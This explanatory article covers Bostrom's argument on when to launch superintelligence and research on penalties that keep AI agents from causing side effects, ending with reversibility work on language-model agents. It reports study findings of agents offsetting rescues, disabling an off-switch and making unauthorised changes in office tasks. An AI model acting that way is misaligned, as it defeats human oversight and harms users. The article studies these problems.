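A delay of about nine years is best for people alive today, while humanity's chance of survival is highest with a delay of about 37 years. Someone who counts only the life-years of existing people would accept a 19% risk of extinction to avoid a longer delay, because most of those people would die of other causes while waiting. Judging a delay only by the eventual probability of extinction ignores those deaths.

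Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because the risk soon becomes low, and very slow progress does too because waiting achieves little. He expects safety research to advance fastest once the finished system is available for study. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, though a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

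People who are old or seriously ill have less time to wait, so they should prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy. Discounting future life-years at 3% a year generally favours a longer delay, because it shrinks the value of the centuries that people might gain, but it can favour a shorter one if life after the launch would be much better. If medicine slowed ageing without superintelligence, people could reasonably wait much longer. Bostrom suggests that a 90% fall in the rate of age-related decline might justify waiting 50 years to launch.

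In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the paper's support for faster AI development "abhorrent" in present circumstances. One reason to resist the paper's conclusion is that the basic calculation adds up life-years regardless of who gets them. By the same calculation, it would also be right to kill 97% of people today if that gave the other 3% 1,400 years each, since 3% of 1,400 is 42, which is more than 40. Few people would accept that trade. Many people also care about their children's future or humanity's survival, and would give up some of their own expected years for it.

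Bostrom doesn't present the result as a complete answer. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he had planned to analyse the timing that minimises existential risk too, but left it for future work. A reply to critics in the discussion of the paper describes concern for existing people as one possible component of a more complex moral view. That is a reasonable defence of the calculation, but it means that how much a government should risk depends on the components the calculation leaves out.

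## Penalising AI agents for putting states out of reach

Some AI researchers want to penalise an agent for actions that reduce what it could bring about later. One version bases the penalty on the probability that the agent, if it tried, would ever reach a given state of the world.

The penalty is meant to prevent side effects. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and its designers decide what earns reward. If they reward a robot only for carrying a box across a room quickly, it earns nothing for avoiding a vase in its path. They could add a penalty for broken vases, but they can't list everything else the robot might damage.

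Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, look for a more general penalty. At each step, the agent receives

task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state),

where d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, and β sets how much this counts. A robot that makes omelettes has to break eggs, and the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty. With a suitable β, the few seconds saved by walking through a vase can't.

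### How reachability works

The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x, y) = the highest achievable average of γ^N,

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor. If the agent never gets there, γ^N counts as zero. With γ = 1, R is therefore the highest achievable probability of ever reaching y. With γ below one, it has the same form as the discounted loss used earlier for waiting times, except that the agent is trying to arrive soon.

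Suppose an agent manages a plot of land that can be a forest, a clearing or a car park. Cutting down the forest and paving a clearing each take one step. If the agent leaves a clearing alone, the forest has a 1% chance of growing back at each step. A car park is permanent. Each cell in the table gives the reachability with γ = 1, then with γ = 0.99.

| From | To forest | To clearing | To car park |
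|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 1; 1 | 1; 0.99 | 1; 0.98 |
| Clearing | 1; 0.50 | 1; 1 | 1; 0.99 |
| Car park | 0; 0 | 0; 0 | 1; 1 |

The forest takes 100 steps on average to grow back. With γ = 1, cutting it down puts nothing out of reach, even if regrowth were to take a million steps on average. With γ = 0.99, cutting it down lowers the forest's reachability to 0.50, or to about 0.0001 if regrowth were to take a million steps.

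Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with the baseline:

d = (1/number of states) × the sum over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0).

The "max" means that gains in reachability count as zero. If the baseline is the untouched forest, the penalty for cutting it down is 0 with γ = 1 and 0.17 with γ = 0.99. The penalty for paving the land is about two-thirds with either value of γ.

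A simpler penalty would be 1 − R(current, baseline), the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. With γ = 1, this "unreachability" is zero for anything the agent can certainly undo and one for anything it can't, so breaking a hundred vases carries the same penalty as breaking one. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, calls this a "what the hell effect", in which a robot that has broken the eggs for an omelette has no reason to avoid further damage.

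Relative reachability only partly solves this. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, two vases give four possible states. Breaking one vase puts two of those states out of reach, so the penalty is one half when γ = 1. Breaking the other raises it to three-quarters. With more vases, each breakage would add half as much as the one before, so the tenth would add only about a thousandth. This happens because the measure counts combinations of broken and intact vases, and the first few breakages already put most of them out of reach. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, which might help.

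### What to compare the agent with

Changing the baseline for this penalty can change what the agent does, whereas it shifts every score equally when actions are scored by the change in eventual probability.

The simplest baseline is the **starting state**. It works if the agent is the only source of change, but otherwise it gives the agent a reason to interfere with changes it didn't cause. Suppose a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer. If the customer eats the sushi, the agent is penalised because it can no longer restore the starting state. It can avoid the penalty by taking the sushi off the belt before it reaches the customer.

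The **inaction** baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never done anything. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent gets a reward for lifting it off. With γ below one, the agent continues to be penalised after the rescue, because the vase is broken in the baseline and an intact vase is a few steps further from every state in which it is broken. To avoid this, the agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this "offsetting".

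The **stepwise inaction** baseline is the state that would result if the agent did nothing for just the current step. After a rescue, the baseline contains an intact vase, so the agent gains nothing by breaking it. But this baseline can miss delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline includes the breakage. To catch this, Krakovna and colleagues simulate two futures, one with the agent's latest action and one without it, in which the agent does nothing from then on, and compare them at every later step.

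Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. If a driver on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so an agent driving the car would get no penalty for spilling coffee in it. Like a count of excess cases, the penalty leaves out harm that would have happened anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline for a driver, but such a default is hard to define for every task.

### Tests in small simulated worlds

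Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices in gridworlds, simulated worlds made of a few squares. Two contained the conveyor belts described above. In the third, a box blocked the way to a goal. If the agent took the shortest route, it pushed the box into a corner and could never move it out. If it took a slightly longer route, it could still move the box afterwards. Each agent trained for 10,000 attempts, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 repetitions.

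| Penalty | Baseline | Leaves the sushi alone | Keeps the vase safe | Keeps the box out of the corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Unreachability | Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Starting state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, γ = 0.99 | Inaction | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability, γ = 1 | Inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
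| Relative reachability, either γ | Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The unreachability measure failed on the box task because both routes were irreversible and so received the maximum penalty. Even after the safer push, the agent ended up on the other side of the box and couldn't restore the exact starting position.

The undiscounted measure did better than the discounted one with the inaction baseline. An agent that has rescued the vase could still break it later, so with γ = 1 the rescue incurs no penalty for the agent to offset. Ignoring delay is therefore an advantage here, although it was a fault in the forest example.

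These results are good evidence about which designs create bad incentives, but weaker evidence that the penalty makes agents safe. The agent with no penalty already behaved well in both belt tests, so only the box test could show whether a penalty prevents damage. Each test also used the β that worked best on it, and the agents had a perfect simulation of doing nothing.

The exact calculation is also impractical in larger worlds, because it compares every pair of states. Twenty objects that can each be in two positions have about a million possible arrangements, which form about a trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a representative sample of states instead.

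### Comparing probabilities of whole futures

Outside a gridworld, an exact state would include the position of every particle, so nearly any action would put almost every exact future state out of reach. Krakovna and colleagues offer a variant that gives credit for reaching similar states, but someone has to decide which differences between states matter.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) had already faced this difficulty in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Partly because the breakfast is apricots instead of biscuits, the voter chooses Alice over Bob, and Alice wins. If we compare the actual future with the one where the AI stayed off, the breakfast decided the election. But nobody could have predicted this, and any number of other small events could have swung the vote.

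They therefore compare probabilities estimated beforehand. Let X be the event that the AI is switched on. They describe the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing figures from the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is a possible combination of values, the penalty is

the largest value, over all V, of |P(V given X) − P(V given not X)|.

The apricots barely change any of these probabilities. An AI that took over the world would probably change many of them.

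Taking the largest single difference can miss a large change, because with so many quantities each combination may be very improbable. Suppose 1,000 combinations are equally likely without the AI, and 1,000 entirely different ones are equally likely with it. The penalty is only 0.001, because no single combination's probability changes by more than that. Adding up the differences would detect the change, and Armstrong and Levinstein allow for "softer" versions of their formula.

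They worry more that a low-impact AI might be useless. If people notice that it has done anything, the news could influence later AI research, economic policy and even philosophy. Any penalty weight low enough to let the AI do something helpful may then also let it do something dangerous.

The proposed remedy is to exempt the intended effect from the penalty. Suppose an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and the stock is chosen at random if the AI is off. The penalty compares the futures with the AI on and off, but only those in which the chosen stock does best. The AI can then make this success much more likely without being penalised for it, but the rest of the world should look as it would after a lucky guess. This works only when people can specify in advance what counts as success, and the advice itself could still be dangerous.

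Krakovna objects that penalties based on distance from the default outcome treat preventing harm the same as causing it, so an agent would be penalised as much for saving a vase as for breaking one. In a later review, *Low-impact agency* (2023), Naiff and Goel still called a formal definition of low impact "elusive".

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra reward functions that it doesn't pursue. The penalty for action a in state s is

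the sum over all extra goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|,

where Qᵢ is the most discounted reward the agent could expect to collect under goal i after that action. They then scale this sum by how well the agent could pursue the extra goals after doing nothing.

The designers may have specified the wrong task, and they want the agent to remain able to do the right one after they correct the mistake. Spilling paint on a factory floor hinders many possible goals, so it probably hinders the right one too. In small gridworlds, the method worked even with only five randomly generated goals.

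An agent using attainable utility preservation, with a perfect model of its surroundings, passed all five of Turner and colleagues' tests. An agent using relative reachability, with the inaction baseline and a discount factor γ just below one, failed two. It put a rescued vase back on the belt and disabled a switch that would have turned it off. Staying on keeps more states within reach, so a penalty only for losses doesn't discourage disabling the switch. Attainable utility preservation also penalises gains, which solves this problem but can discourage useful improvements.

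Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and penalised gains, so the comparison is mostly about those two choices. Their method has a clearer advantage in scale, since it needs estimates for a limited set of goals instead of every pair of states. The follow-up paper *Avoiding side effects in complex environments* extends the method to much larger simulated worlds.

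Both methods measure what the agent could do, which may differ from what people could do. A robot that locks someone out of a room and keeps the key loses few options of its own. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this objection to attainable utility preservation and to a later method from Krakovna's group. The later method, described in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), rewards an agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks.

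### From gridworlds to language models

According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), impact measures are hard to apply to advanced agents because the measures require an observable state, and these agents work in open-ended settings that are only partly observable. Recent work on language models has mostly dropped the calculation over all states and kept the comparison with a cautious default or the idea of reversibility.

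*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty from attainable utility preservation. Weaker models score each action the agent might take, and the penalty is the total difference between those scores and the scores for a cautious default. The weight on the penalty rises after a violation and falls after safe actions. In a text-based adventure game with a target violation rate of 15%, the penalised agent's rate was 12.7%, compared with 21.5% for an unrestrained agent, and both earned about the same reward. Overman and Bayati note that controlling a long-run rate is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

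Other researchers judge the reversibility of each tool an agent can use, such as a command that deletes a file. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) counts an action as having a side effect if it changes certain outside systems, compared with doing nothing, and the agent can't freely reverse the change within set limits on time and cost. Reachability without a deadline would treat a change that takes a century to undo as harmless, but this definition doesn't. *POLAR* (2026) instead scores reversibility from 0 to 1, with a lower score if a later action can only partly make up for the first.

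Such ratings can't depend on the tool alone. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions into five classes of reversibility and finds that recovery depends on whether anyone saved the earlier state and on what has changed since. The paper's system held back the relevant action for approval in all 29 recorded runs with attacks, while a rule that only separated reading from writing did so in 18. The system added nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs.

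In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) trace this concern to Krakovna's work. They label sending an email "destructive" even though the mailbox only gains a message, because nobody can make the recipient unread it. They trained small models to ask before taking such actions, but the habit carried over only partly to unfamiliar tools. Training the models to avoid examples of bad actions, in addition to training them on good ones, brought no further improvement.

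Side effects are still common when AI agents do ordinary office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and found unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. Many came from ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question first. Unauthorised changes occurred in 4.1% of successful runs on unambiguous tasks.

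This benchmark measures permission instead of reachability, so a stray comment that someone can delete counts as a violation, while a permanent deletion the user requested does not. Telling three of the models to ask for confirmation cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but lowered the share of tasks they completed by 13 to 17 percentage points.
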